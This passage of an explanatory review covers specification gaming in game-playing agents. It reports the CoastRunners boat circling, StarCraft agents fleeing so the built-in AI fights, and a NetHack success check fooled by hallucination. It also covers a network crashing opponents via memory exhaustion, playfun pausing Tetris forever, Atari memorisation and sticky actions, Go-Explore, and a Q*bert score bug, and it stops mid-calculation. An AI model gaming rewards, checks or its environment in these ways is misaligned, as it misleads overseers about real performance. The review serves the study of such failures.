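# Game-playing AI agents that exploit their setup: unfair input, speed, rule and access advantages, and what they do to claims of capability

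## How a game-playing agent comes to exploit its setup

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game. Researchers have used such programs to measure progress in artificial intelligence since the field began, because games are easy to simulate, have explicit rules and usually end in a score. Many modern agents learn by reinforcement learning: the agent plays, receives a number called the reward, and changes its play to increase the reward. What it learns depends on its setup as well as the game. The setup consists of the designers' decisions about what the agent can see, which commands it can give and how quickly, how each game starts, and what counts as a good result. An oversight in these decisions can let the score rise for reasons that have little to do with skill.

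The general name for the problem is specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, defined it as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They compared it to a student who gets the right answers by copying someone else's homework but learns nothing. Krakovna also maintains a public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which had around 60 cases when the article appeared.

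Many researchers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" to mean the same thing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes them, using "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for those it produces once it is in use. The distinction hardly matters for an agent that trains on the game it is scored on, but it matters more for language models, which often encounter a game only after training.

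The standard example is a boat race. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a computer game in which most people take the aim to be finishing first. The game awards no points for progress around the course, only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers used the game's score as the reward, on the assumption that it would reflect racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, and still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. (Krakovna and her co-authors later called the points a "shaping reward", meaning extra reward that guides learning. By OpenAI's account they were simply the game's own score.)

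The episode is old, but agents still fail in the same way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a suite of small test environments, each with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents in a boat race of this kind, and one agent moved back and forth between two cells, collecting reward without going round the track.

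### Where the fault can lie

In the boat race, the fault lay in the reward, but a score can mislead even when the reward is exactly right. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II in which each agent controls a single unit in a small battle, has produced both problems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from the researchers involved. In one case, as in the boat race, the fault was in the reward. It included points for damage, and the agents learned to let certain enemies regrow their shields so that they could shoot the shields off again.

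In experiments without such extra points, the agents ran out of the area where the training software controlled the units, and StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers wanted wins and rewarded wins, but they had overlooked a boundary in the software, which they then repaired. Dharna and colleagues admit that the distinction between a fault in the software and a fault in the reward is fuzzy, because the same behaviour would have counted as a fault in the reward if the researchers had instead introduced a penalty for leaving the area.

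A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists separate checks for faults in the reward, the simulator, the observations, the actions, the end of an episode and the evaluation. For games, a division into seven parts is more convenient:

- Observations are what the agent receives about the game. OpenAI's agents for the team battle game Dota 2 could read the health of every unit in sight at once, whereas a person has to click on each unit, as Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, point out.
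- Actions are the commands it can give. The same Dota 2 agents named an ability, a target and an offset in a single command, with no mouse to aim.
- Timing covers how soon and how often it can act. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives its agents' reaction time in that fighting game as 33 milliseconds, against more than 200 for people.
- Starts and resets fix where play begins and what happens after a failure. PlayFun, a program that also paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, let its character die in the game Bubble Bobble because dying moved it to a useful place. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes both cases.
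- Rules fix what the game permits. In a simulated football exercise from the same list, an attacker facing only a goalkeeper kicked the ball out of play. The goalkeeper then had to throw it in, which left a clear shot at goal.
- Scoring turns play into a number. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. It stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, and the success check accepted another monster that had taken on the Oracle's appearance. Dharna and colleagues report a success rate of 40 percent, which the researchers first took for a breakthrough.
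- Access to the machine is whatever the agent can do to the computer that runs the game. Programs evolved for one strategy game found ways to crash it, because the selection process was more likely to delete programs that lost.

Designers chose the Dota 2 interface and the Smash Bros. reaction time knowingly. Nobody planned the throw-in or the hallucinated Oracle.

### Fairness between people and machines

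Canaan and colleagues asked the related question of when a contest between a person and a program is fair, and they proposed seven categories.

| Category | What the two players should have in common |
|---|---|
| Input | The same information in the same form, such as a screen and not a list of objects |
| Output | The same possible actions, with the same limits on speed, strength and precision |
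| Experience | The same time spent on this game and on related ones |
| Knowledge | The same material compiled by others, such as books of chess openings |
| Compute | The same computing power, whether one measures energy, positions searched or money |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fear, joy and fatigue |
| Common-sense | The same background knowledge, for example that dragons are dangerous and coins worth having |

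People currently have the advantage in common sense, but only people get tired. Canaan and colleagues conclude that no match can be fair in all seven respects unless the machine is more or less a flesh-and-blood human. They also note that contests between humans usually regulate only input and output. People praise a grandmaster for calculating further ahead than a rival, but may consider it unfair when a machine does the same.

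Unequal conditions do not always distort a result. A human assistant placed the stones for AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and a robot arm would not have made it a better Go player. A score can also mislead when the agent has no unfair advantage, since a person could circle the CoastRunners lagoon just as the agent did. The categories are therefore a good guide to where a comparison with humans may go wrong, but they can't be used to work out how much of a given score came from the setup.

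### Why training finds the advantage

An agent typically begins by acting more or less at random. The learning rule then makes actions that preceded high reward more likely and other actions less likely, and this repeats, often over a huge number of games. The update depends only on the size of the reward, so stepping over an invisible boundary is reinforced as strongly as outmanoeuvring an opponent if both earn the same reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the hypothetical example of a software error that gives the agent reward, which to the agent is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

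The unintended route is also often easier to learn. In the StarCraft experiments, agents needed only one simple habit to run off the battlefield, while winning required precise control of every unit and coordination among agents that learn separately. Rising rewards, the usual sign of progress, don't reveal the problem. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalled that the rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan until they looked at the behaviour.

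Better algorithms do not solve this problem and may make it worse. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole where a weaker one would have produced something closer to the intended solution. The NetHack case is consistent with this warning, because earlier algorithms tested on the game had never found the hallucination trick.

### Two tests for a setup advantage

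The average score that an agent earns in a given setup can be written as J(agent, setup). A headline such as "wins 95 percent of its matches" reports one value of J, but readers tend to take it as a fact about the agent alone. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish performance, which is observable behaviour, from competence, which is the underlying knowledge. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates that either can occur without the other, using the examples of a student who performs well by cheating and a competent student who fails because of anxiety.

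*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that anyone can design a score that never diverges from what it is meant to measure. It calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. It proves that, across all possible ways of playing, including randomised ones, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. This definition compares two rewards, but for a setup advantage it is more practical to compare two setups.

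Suppose one agent is trained in the original setup and another is trained from scratch in the same setup without the suspected advantage.

- The switch-off test compares J(A, S) with J(A, S′): the same agent, with no further training, before and after the removal.
- The retraining test compares J(A, S) with J(B, S′): the original result against that of a new agent which never had the advantage.

If the fault is in the scoring itself, one rule has to score all the games, or the numbers mean different things.

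A hypothetical example shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose that in a duelling game an agent can either charge its opponent or keep its distance. If it charges, the opponent attacks once, and the agent wins if it dodges and loses otherwise. An agent with very fast reactions dodges 95 percent of attacks, while an agent with human-speed reactions dodges 30 percent. Keeping its distance depends on positioning, so speed does not help, and an agent that has practised it wins 60 percent of the time.

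Trained with fast reactions, agent A learns to seek fights, because charging wins 95 percent of matches and nothing else comes close. Slow it to human speed without retraining and it still charges, and now wins 30 percent. Agent B, which trained at human speed, found early on that charging loses, so it keeps its distance and wins 60 percent. The drop in the switch-off test splits into two pieces:

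J(A, S) − J(A, S′) = [J(A, S) − J(B, S′)] + [J(B, S′) − J(A, S′)]

0.95 − 0.30 = (0.95 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.30)

Of the 65 points that A loses, 35 are the gap between the best results with and without the speed. The other 30 come from habits that made sense only at high speed. A's score of 30 percent should not be called its "real" skill, but A should not be credited with B's 60 percent either, because it may hardly have practised keeping its distance.

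Image recognition has a real case with the same structure. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90 percent of the pixels in each picture. A network trained on intact pictures recognised about 77 percent of those, but only 0.5 percent of the blanked ones. Networks trained on blanked pictures recognised 63.5 percent of them. Most of the drop therefore came from the blanked pictures being unlike those the first network had trained on, and only a modest part from the missing information.

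The switch-off test takes little effort, but it measures only whether an agent, as trained, relies on a particular advantage. A small drop in performance when the advantage is removed is good evidence that it does not. A large drop shows that it does, but not how well the agent could play without the advantage if it had time to adapt.

The retraining test estimates how well an agent can play without the advantage. It requires at least one full training run, and preferably several. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition because results vary from run to run. They also concede that the retrained model is a different model from the original, so its results are indirect evidence about what the original had learned. If the retrained agent does as well as the original, the advantage may not have helped, or some other feature of the setup may have taken its place.

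If an agent does badly when retrained without an advantage, the training method may be the cause. The early Smash Bros. agents coped with short delays to their actions but got much worse as the delays grew. *At Human Speed* (2018) then added a network that predicts the state of the game at the moment an action will take effect, and agents with this network could challenge world-class players at human-like reaction times. Retraining with the older method would have made speed seem more necessary than it was.

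Both tests require somebody to suspect the advantage before removing it, which is probably their most important limit in practice.

### Which advantages count

Researchers who agree on these numbers can still disagree about what counts as specification gaming. On a narrow view, the term covers only exploits that the agent discovered. An agent with fast reactions that plays a fast game is, on this view, doing what its designers equipped it to do, and calling this gaming attributes a human decision to the machine. Krakovna's list mostly follows this view. A copy from April 2024 includes the boat race and the paused Tetris game, but has no entry for the Dota 2 agents, the Smash Bros. agents or AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, which drew much criticism for its control of many units at once. Some go further and defend such play. Canaan and colleagues cite the argument that research on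 AlphaStar serves real-world problems, where a strategy built on a machine's strengths is welcome.

The wider view also counts advantages that the designers granted but underrated, provided that training came to depend on them. One argument for this view comes from the DeepMind article, which includes the choice of training environment in "task specification" and describes the typical mistake as a detail that "simply never occurred to the designer". Designers who knowingly allow fast reactions may not foresee that a whole style of play will develop around the speed, as it did in the invented duel. The view requires dependence because some difference between person and machine always remains, and would otherwise always count. The switch-off test is a way to check for this dependence.

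The wider view is better for judging what a score measures. The duelling agent's 95 percent overstates its skill at human speed by the same amount whether its designers chose the reaction time or the agent found a bug that provided it. The narrow view is more useful for deciding what to repair, because people need to watch the agent play to catch the exploits it discovers, whereas designers can test an advantage they granted before they announce a result. Neither view provides a sharp boundary. Krakovna and colleagues place gaming on the same spectrum as admired surprises such as Move 37, the unorthodox move that helped AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and say there is no objective way to tell the two apart.

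## Early programs that exploited the machine: crashed opponents and a paused Tetris

Winning by crashing the opponent is far from Move 37 on that spectrum. A program won this way in 1997, in a graduate course on artificial intelligence that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin. The course ended with a tournament in which the students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most entries searched ahead through possible moves. One was a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. An evolutionary algorithm had set those numbers by trying out many candidates, copying the best ones with random changes, and repeating this for many generations.

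Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* how the network won. It took the board as input and output the coordinates of its move. To cover a board without edges, the network's author used units with an exponential activation function, so a modest change inside the network could produce a huge change in the output. If a coordinate were eˣ, x = 3 would put the stone about 20 squares from the centre, and x = 14 would put it about 1.2 million.

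Networks that opened with a very distant move won many games. The opposing programs kept a copy of the board in memory and enlarged it to fit each new stone. If a program stored a square grid with one byte per square, a stone a million squares away in both directions would require a million megabytes, and an ordinary computer of the time had a few dozen. The opponent ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

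A tournament needs a rule for programs that stop responding, and a forfeit was reasonable because it discourages people from entering unreliable programs. But the rule makes sense only if a program's crash is its own author's fault. The evolutionary algorithm used only the results of games, so a win by crashing the opponent counted as much as a win by five in a row.

The move itself may not have broken any rule. Lehman and colleagues call such moves "non-existent", and *Specification Gaming Examples* calls them invalid, but every square exists on an infinite board. If the moves were legal, the opponents had a bug, which their programmers could have avoided by storing a list of occupied squares instead of a grid. The network could affect the other programs only through its moves, unlike the language models that later changed the files of a chess game.

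Repairing the opponents and replaying the matches would have shown how well the network played without the exploit. It would probably have done badly, since placing a stone a million squares away wastes a turn. Lehman and colleagues report no rematch and no count of the wins. They chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions because the stories were surprising, so the collection is good evidence that evolved programs find such exploits, but it doesn't show how often they do.

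In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) evolved programs to find flaws in a strategy game's rules, and some escaped deletion by crashing the game. One program starved a hero until he was so weak that he recruited a troop of zero people. The troop's first death took its count to minus one. Because the game removed only troops with a count of exactly zero, this one could not die and eventually crashed a battle.

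### Learning what counts as winning

A program can also exploit the pause button. Tom Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, described two programs for playing games on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a home console from the 1980s. Learnfun derives a goal from a recording of a person playing, and playfun looks for button presses that advance that goal. Murphy presented them at SIGBOVIK, a conference held every 1 April that, as Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* notes, prominently features spoof research. The programs are real, although the paper is full of jokes.

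The NES has 2,048 bytes of general memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. With so little space, games usually keep each important fact in a fixed place. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world, and another the level within that world. Learnfun has no information about what any byte means and does not use the picture or sound. It is based only on the assumption that some numbers go up when a player is winning.

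A single byte often isn't enough to track progress. After World 1-4 Mario goes to World 2-1, so the level number falls even though he has advanced. Learnfun therefore looks for lists of bytes that never fall in lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary, from one moment of the recording to the next. It compares two moments by the first byte in the list and moves to the next byte only to break a tie.

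Here are five moments from an invented recording, with a "music" byte that tracks the console's place in the soundtrack:

| Moment | World | Level | Position | Time left | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 40 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 80 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 60 | 50 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 99 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 70 | 5 |

1. Learnfun begins with an empty list, which leaves every pair of neighbouring moments tied.
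2. It looks for bytes that never fall across a tied pair and rise across at least one. Only world and music qualify.
3. It picks one of them at random. Suppose it picks world, which separates moments 3 and 4 and leaves the other three pairs tied.
4. Level now qualifies, because its only fall came between moments 3 and 4. If learnfun adds level, two pairs remain tied, and position rises across both.
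5. Adding position breaks the last ties. The finished list is (world, level, position), a good description of progress in the game.

Time left never qualifies, while music qualifies at every step. Because music always rises, it breaks all remaining ties as soon as learnfun picks it. The same recording can therefore also produce (music), (world, music) and (world, level, music), the first of which goes up whatever the player does.

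Murphy expected some lists to be poor, so learnfun generates many, from the whole recording and from parts of it, and gives each one a weight. It ranks the distinct values a list took during the recording, then subtracts the relative rank of the first value from that of the last to get the weight. In the example, each of the four lists takes five values and climbs from rank 0/5 to rank 4/5, so all four receive a weight of 0.8. The weight depends only on where a list starts and ends, so a clock that rises throughout the recording can score as well as a real measure of progress. Among the lists learnfun produced for Tetris, Murphy noticed what appeared to be frame counters, which rose smoothly throughout the recording.

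Learnfun also cuts the player's button presses into "motifs" of ten frames (a sixth of a second) and counts how often each occurs. Playfun plays mostly by stringing these motifs together.

### Searching by going back in time

Playfun runs the games on an emulator, software that imitates the console. The emulator can save and restore the complete state of the machine, and pressing the same buttons from the same state always gives the same result. Murphy first had the program try all 256 combinations of the eight buttons for one frame, restoring the saved state each time, and keep the combination that raised the most lists. This failed ("At best, Mario twitches in place," he wrote) because one frame of input rarely affects progress on the next.

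The finished version looks much further ahead. It maintains 40 "futures", each a sequence of button presses lasting up to 800 frames, or about 13 seconds, and works in rounds:

1. It saves the state of the game and takes the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move.
2. It plays one of these moves and then tries all 40 futures from the resulting position, going back after each.
3. It compares the memory at the end of each attempt with the memory at the start, and credits the move for the lists that went up.
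4. After doing this for every move, it commits to the one with the highest score. It then replaces the worst futures and extends the others.

Each sixth of a second of play can therefore involve 1,600 attempts. Playfun also returns from time to time to a point several hundred frames earlier and checks whether another route would have been better. On a fast desktop computer, 16 seconds of play took about an hour. The result is a fixed recording of button presses, and the program never learns a way of playing that it could use without the search. (Go-Explore, an agent for Atari games, later relied on restoring emulator states too.)

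### How the programs played

Playfun completed the first level of Super Mario Bros. every time. The latest version also completed the second level in each of about three attempts, but it had limited success on the third level. It found a bug that let Mario "stomp" on an enemy above him if he was moving downwards when they touched. Murphy had developed the method on this game, and once spent about six weekends working on a single ledge where Mario collected coins and then got stuck. He fixed this by correcting an error in how learnfun weighted its lists, which suggests that the program's goal had been holding it back more than its search.

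In a forum discussion among people who use emulators to play games as fast as possible, one member objected that BisqBot, an earlier program written for Super Mario Bros., had got several worlds into the game. Patashu, in *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, replied that BisqBot's author had to specify what was good and bad in that game, whereas Murphy's program derived its goals from watching someone play. Both programs tried out button presses and then went back, so BisqBot's greater success probably came partly from its author's instructions, although the two searches differed in other ways.

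In Pac-Man, playfun sent the character straight at ghosts that turned away just in time, and it slipped twice into a tiny gap between two of them. A person would need extraordinary nerve and timing to play like this, but playfun had already tried the move and checked the result. It still lost on the first level with 13 dots left, because none of the futures it tried reached them.

In Bubble Bobble, a dinosaur called Bub traps monsters in bubbles. Playfun wasted his early lives. When Bub died, he soon reappeared in a corner of the screen, and Murphy thought the program treated this as a quick way to get there. *Specification Gaming Examples* says that the program died "deliberately", which is a stronger claim than Murphy's. The lists rewarded changes in memory, and apparently none of them penalized losing a life enough to outweigh the new position. On the last life, playfun played more carefully.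 In one difficult position it paused for about a thousand frames, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. It reached level 5, while Murphy's own recording had stopped at the beginning of level 4.

Playfun failed at Tetris. The player has to arrange falling pieces into complete rows, which then disappear, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Placing any piece earns a few points, so playfun stacked them quickly and, in Murphy's judgement, worse than at random. It completed no rows. Just before the last piece would have ended the game, playfun paused it and never resumed.

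### Why it paused

Playfun could press Start because the person in the recording had used it to get through the menus, which put it among the motifs. On the NES, Start also pauses the game. During a pause, the score and the pieces don't change, but the music byte and similar counters continue to rise, so pausing registers as modest progress. In the final position of Tetris, every future that resumed play soon led to the end of the game. The goal did not penalize pausing, and no time limit forced a result.

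Murphy had already seen part of this problem during development, when the program sometimes filled all its futures with waiting. He attributed this to the same counters, and responded by limiting how much weight a motif could gain and keeping some futures completely random. These measures made the search more varied, but waiting still scored as well as before.

In Bubble Bobble, pausing also gave Playfun more time to search for better futures. The program has to commit to ten frames in every round, even when all of its futures are bad. During a pause those frames do no harm, and the program can discard bad futures and generate new ones. A thousand paused frames gave it about a hundred extra rounds, or roughly an hour of computing at its usual speed. Murphy disliked the idea of simply forbidding the pause button and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead.

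### Intended and unintended advantages

Murphy deliberately let playfun read the game's memory and go back in time, and the full title of his paper includes the words "Time Travel". A person with a controller can do neither, so we can learn little about relative skill by comparing playfun's results with human ones. Murphy points out that playfun got further in some games than his own short recordings, but he also writes that it has a "huge advantage over human players" against the ghosts in Pac-Man, which he connects with time travel. Testing playfun without rewinding would not reveal much, because it could not compare moves at all and would only press buttons at random, in proportion to how often a person had pressed them.

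The pause was different, because Murphy had allowed the button only by leaving it in the recording. Without it, playfun would still have completed no rows in Tetris, since it had none when it paused and the game was about to end. But the pause was the only reason it avoided losing. How much pausing helped in Bubble Bobble is uncertain, since playfun might have lost its last life without the extra search. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later version was about to lose an ice hockey game when it exploited a bug that made an opposing player vanish, which forced a draw.

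Murphy showed that a short recording and a simple rule about rising numbers can be enough to get through parts of several games. He did not adjust the settings for any of them except Super Mario Bros., and in a talk later that year he said that the approach worked on dozens of games without modification, with some results impressive and others "hilariously bad". The successes are evidence that the goal and the search sometimes fit a game well, but they don't show that playfun could play at normal speed, work from the picture on the screen, or cope if a ghost turned the other way.

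## Atari: repeatable emulators, score bugs and claims of superhuman play

Playfun's search worked because its emulator always produced the same game from the same inputs. This property also affected a much larger body of research on an older console, the Atari 2600. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues published the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which connects a learning program to an Atari emulator and about 60 games. They wanted to encourage general methods that could learn many games without game-specific information.

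An agent in the ALE receives the screen image or the contents of the console's 128 bytes of memory. It responds with one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The reward is usually the change in the game's score. A frame lasts a sixtieth of a second, but most agents choose an action only every fourth frame and hold it in between.

The ALE became one of the main tests in reinforcement learning after DeepMind used it for the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned from the screen and matched a human player in many of the games. Hundreds of papers followed. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found that researchers were testing agents under such different rules that direct comparisons could be misleading. They were especially concerned that an agent could get a high score by memorising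 a game.

### Why the same inputs gave the same game

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains how programmers worked around this. Many games used a formula that produced an irregular-looking series of numbers, always from the same starting number stored on the cartridge. The game advanced the series once per frame, even during the title screen. Because people take a slightly different time to start playing, each session began at a different point in the series. Other games used the player's actions as a source of randomness.

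Neither method works for a computer program, which can start on exactly the same frame every time and repeat its actions perfectly. In the early ALE, every game began in the same state, and a given sequence of actions always had the same result. An agent could therefore do well by finding a good sequence and repeating it, without reacting to anything on the screen.

Some of Machado's co-authors had built a program called the Brute to exploit this determinism. The Brute stores every sequence of actions it has tried in a branching tree, along with the rewards. In a game of chance, a program has to try an action many times to estimate its average result, but in the early ALE one try was enough because the result never changed. The Brute works backwards through the tree to find the sequence with the highest total reward and replays it, occasionally taking a random action in case another sequence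 scores higher. It also records the screens, but these add no information in a deterministic game because the actions determine what will appear.

After 50 million frames of training, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, but did worse in three other games. In an earlier comparison that Machado and colleagues cite, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. A score from the deterministic ALE could not show whether an agent had learned to play or had only found one sequence of actions that scored well, though these results don't mean that the learning methods had also memorised their games.

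Hausknecht and Stone tested this with two agents whose neural networks had evolved on the Atari games. The first evolved in the deterministic games and relied on memorised sequences. The second evolved with a 0.5 percent chance of a random action on each frame, or about one every three seconds, and scored lower than the first when nothing was random. The researchers then ran a switch-off test for repeatability by adding randomness for both agents without retraining them.

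Hausknecht and Stone tried three ways of adding randomness. Waiting for a random number of frames, up to 499, before the start changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. The wait also badly hurt the other agent's performance. Occasional random actions, even at a rate of 0.5 percent, sharply reduced the memorising agent's scores. They preferred the third method, repeating the previous action at random, because it was just as effective against memorisation and had very little effect on the other agent.

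### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues turned this idea into a standard they called sticky actions. On every frame, the emulator carries out the agent's new action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous one with probability 0.25. If it repeats the old action, the new one has the same 0.75 probability on the next frame.

Suppose a memorised sequence contains n changes of action, each of which has to happen on exactly the right frame. The chance that all of them arrive on time is 0.75ⁿ:

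- for 10 changes, 5.6 percent
- for 20 changes, 0.3 percent
- for 100 changes, less than one in a trillion

An agent that acts every fourth frame makes 4,500 decisions in five minutes of play. Many of them don't need perfect timing, because a character walking down a corridor can usually turn a frame late. But if even a hundred do, the sequence has almost no chance of working as recorded. After one late jump, an enemy may be somewhere else, which makes the rest of the recording useless.

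An agent that responds to the screen is affected much less. The average delay is 0.25/0.75, or a third of a frame, about 6 milliseconds. The chance that the emulator ignores a new action for all four frames is 0.25⁴, or 0.4 percent. The agent also sees the result of any delay and can correct for it.

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN again with sticky actions. The table gives their average scores, next to scores for random play from Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*

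| Game | Random play | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 269 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 414 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 88 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute did about as well as random play in all five games, while DQN's scores barely changed. Both programs were retrained from scratch, and the Brute couldn't find a new way to play in 50 million frames, so its failure wasn't just a matter of one recording going wrong. A third method, which learned from hand-designed features of the screen, lost up to a fifth of its score.

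Before sticky actions, the most common precaution was to begin each test with up to 30 idle steps. This allows only 31 possible openings, and after the opening the game is as repeatable as before. Machado and colleagues say that programs like the Brute still do well under this rule. Replacing some actions with random ones would disrupt memorisation throughout the game, but it can be unfair to a careful player. In Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, one random hop near the edge can cost a life. With sticky actions, an agent that releases the joystick before reaching the edge will probably be safe.

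### Go-Explore

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps and must make a long series of climbs and jumps to score even the first points. Random play scores zero, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has nothing to learn from. In November 2018 Uber AI Labs announced that its new method, Go-Explore, had solved the game. According to the announcement, as quoted in *Go-Explore solves Montezumas Revenge* (Brain Networks Laboratory, 2018), the method scored more than 400,000 on average and more than 2,000,000 at best, and once reached level 159.

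Go-Explore begins by searching the game with the emulator's save and restore functions. It shrinks each screen to a small, coarse image and groups screens that produce the same image into one "cell". For each cell, its archive holds a saved game and the best sequence of actions that led there. It then picks a cell, restores its saved game, acts at random for 100 steps and adds anything new to the archive. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argue that earlier methods failed because they lost track of promising places, or took so many random actions on the way back that they never arrived. Restoring a saved game avoids both problems.

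Go-Explore scored highest when it was given extra information. Small hand-written programs read the level and the character's room, position and keys from the screen, and Go-Explore used these to define its cells. Without this help, it averaged over 35,000 points, which Uber described as more than three times the previous best.

Go-Explore's search, much like the Brute, produces only a recording, so a second phase trains a neural network on the best recordings. Training starts near the end of a recording and moves the starting point earlier as the network improves. The trained network chooses its actions from the screen and no longer needs saved games.

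Uber had not used sticky actions in the tests behind its announcement, and critics objected immediately. The Register (2018) reported the argument that the method worked because Montezuma's Revenge was deterministic. *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* (Irpan, 2018) called the headlines "eye-popping" and noted the controversy on the day of the announcement.

The Uber team reran the second phase with sticky actions. The average with extra information was 281,264, at least 30 percent below the original figure. Without the extra information it was 33,836, only slightly lower than before. The critics were right that the easier test had raised the headline score, but most of the score remained with sticky actions.

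The later results were much better. Ecoffet and colleagues reported that, with the coarse images alone, the search averaged 24,758 and the trained network 43,791, even though only the network was tested with sticky actions. They attribute the network's higher score partly to its greater skill at collecting small rewards and partly to its learning from ten searches. The best previous method tested with sticky actions had scored 11,618. With extra information, the network averaged 1,731,645, more than the human world record of about 1.2 million. Each game stopped after 400,000 frames, just under two hours, but one agent that played on for 58 hours often scored over 40 million.

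Sticky actions in the final test do not remove the advantage of restoring saved games during the search. Ecoffet and colleagues tested that advantage by building a version that had to play its way back to each cell, with sticky actions throughout. This version also used the extra information, and it averaged 97,728, about 6 percent of the score with saved games but eight times the previous best. In Pitfall, the average fell from 102,571 to 20,093.

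Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that Go-Explore's success is "not merely a result" of restoring saved games. The numbers support this, but restoring saved games also appears to have been a large advantage. The exact size of that advantage is uncertain because the version that didn't restore saved games was still improving when training ended.

Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark should allow this. Toromanoff and colleagues require sticky actions in training as well as testing, because they consider this closer to realistic tasks. The Uber team argued for benchmarks of both kinds. Engineers often train robots in simulators, which can also save and restore their state. Ecoffet and colleagues used the same approach to teach a simulated robot arm to put objects on shelves. The trained network's score is good evidence of how well it plays, but it can't be fairly compared with the scores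 of methods that had to learn without saved games.

### Bugs that paid

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes another case from Montezuma's Revenge. Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player collects jewels for a short time before the game moves on to the next level. Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that kept the character in the room indefinitely, so it could collect unlimited points.

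*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports a similar bug in Q*bert, found while testing whether a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could compete with modern ones. In each round, the method tested 798 altered copies of a neural network and combined the 50 best into the network for the next round. Q*bert players are supposed to change the colour of every platform in the pyramid and then go on to the next level. One network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game did not advance to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points.

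Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested this network 30 times, with up to 30 idle steps at the start of each game. It scored low in 22 games, but its average was 263,242, almost all of it from the eight games in which the bug worked. Networks from two other training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Machado and colleagues had already noted that a perfectly timed sequence could trigger a bug in Q*bert, and cited this as a reason to add randomness throughout a game and not only at the start. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported no test with sticky actions, but an exploit that usually failed after a short wait would probably have worked less often with them.

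Another Q*bert network learned to score points in a loop without exploiting a bug. It let an enemy come close and then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it did this again and again.

Faults in the emulator could also lower a score. Toromanoff and colleagues found that when an agent reached a million points in Asterix, the emulator gave a reward of minus one million and the score restarted from zero. An almost perfect player could therefore finish with any score up to a million and appear worse than a weaker one. In Battle Zone, some games never ended, even after 20 hours of random actions.

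### What "superhuman" meant

Scores in different Atari games have very different scales, so researchers usually convert them to a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play gets 0 percent and the human baseline gets 100 percent. In Q*bert, random play scores 189 and the baseline is 13,455. The network that found the bug therefore gets

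100% × (263,242 − 189) / (13,455 − 189) = 1,983%

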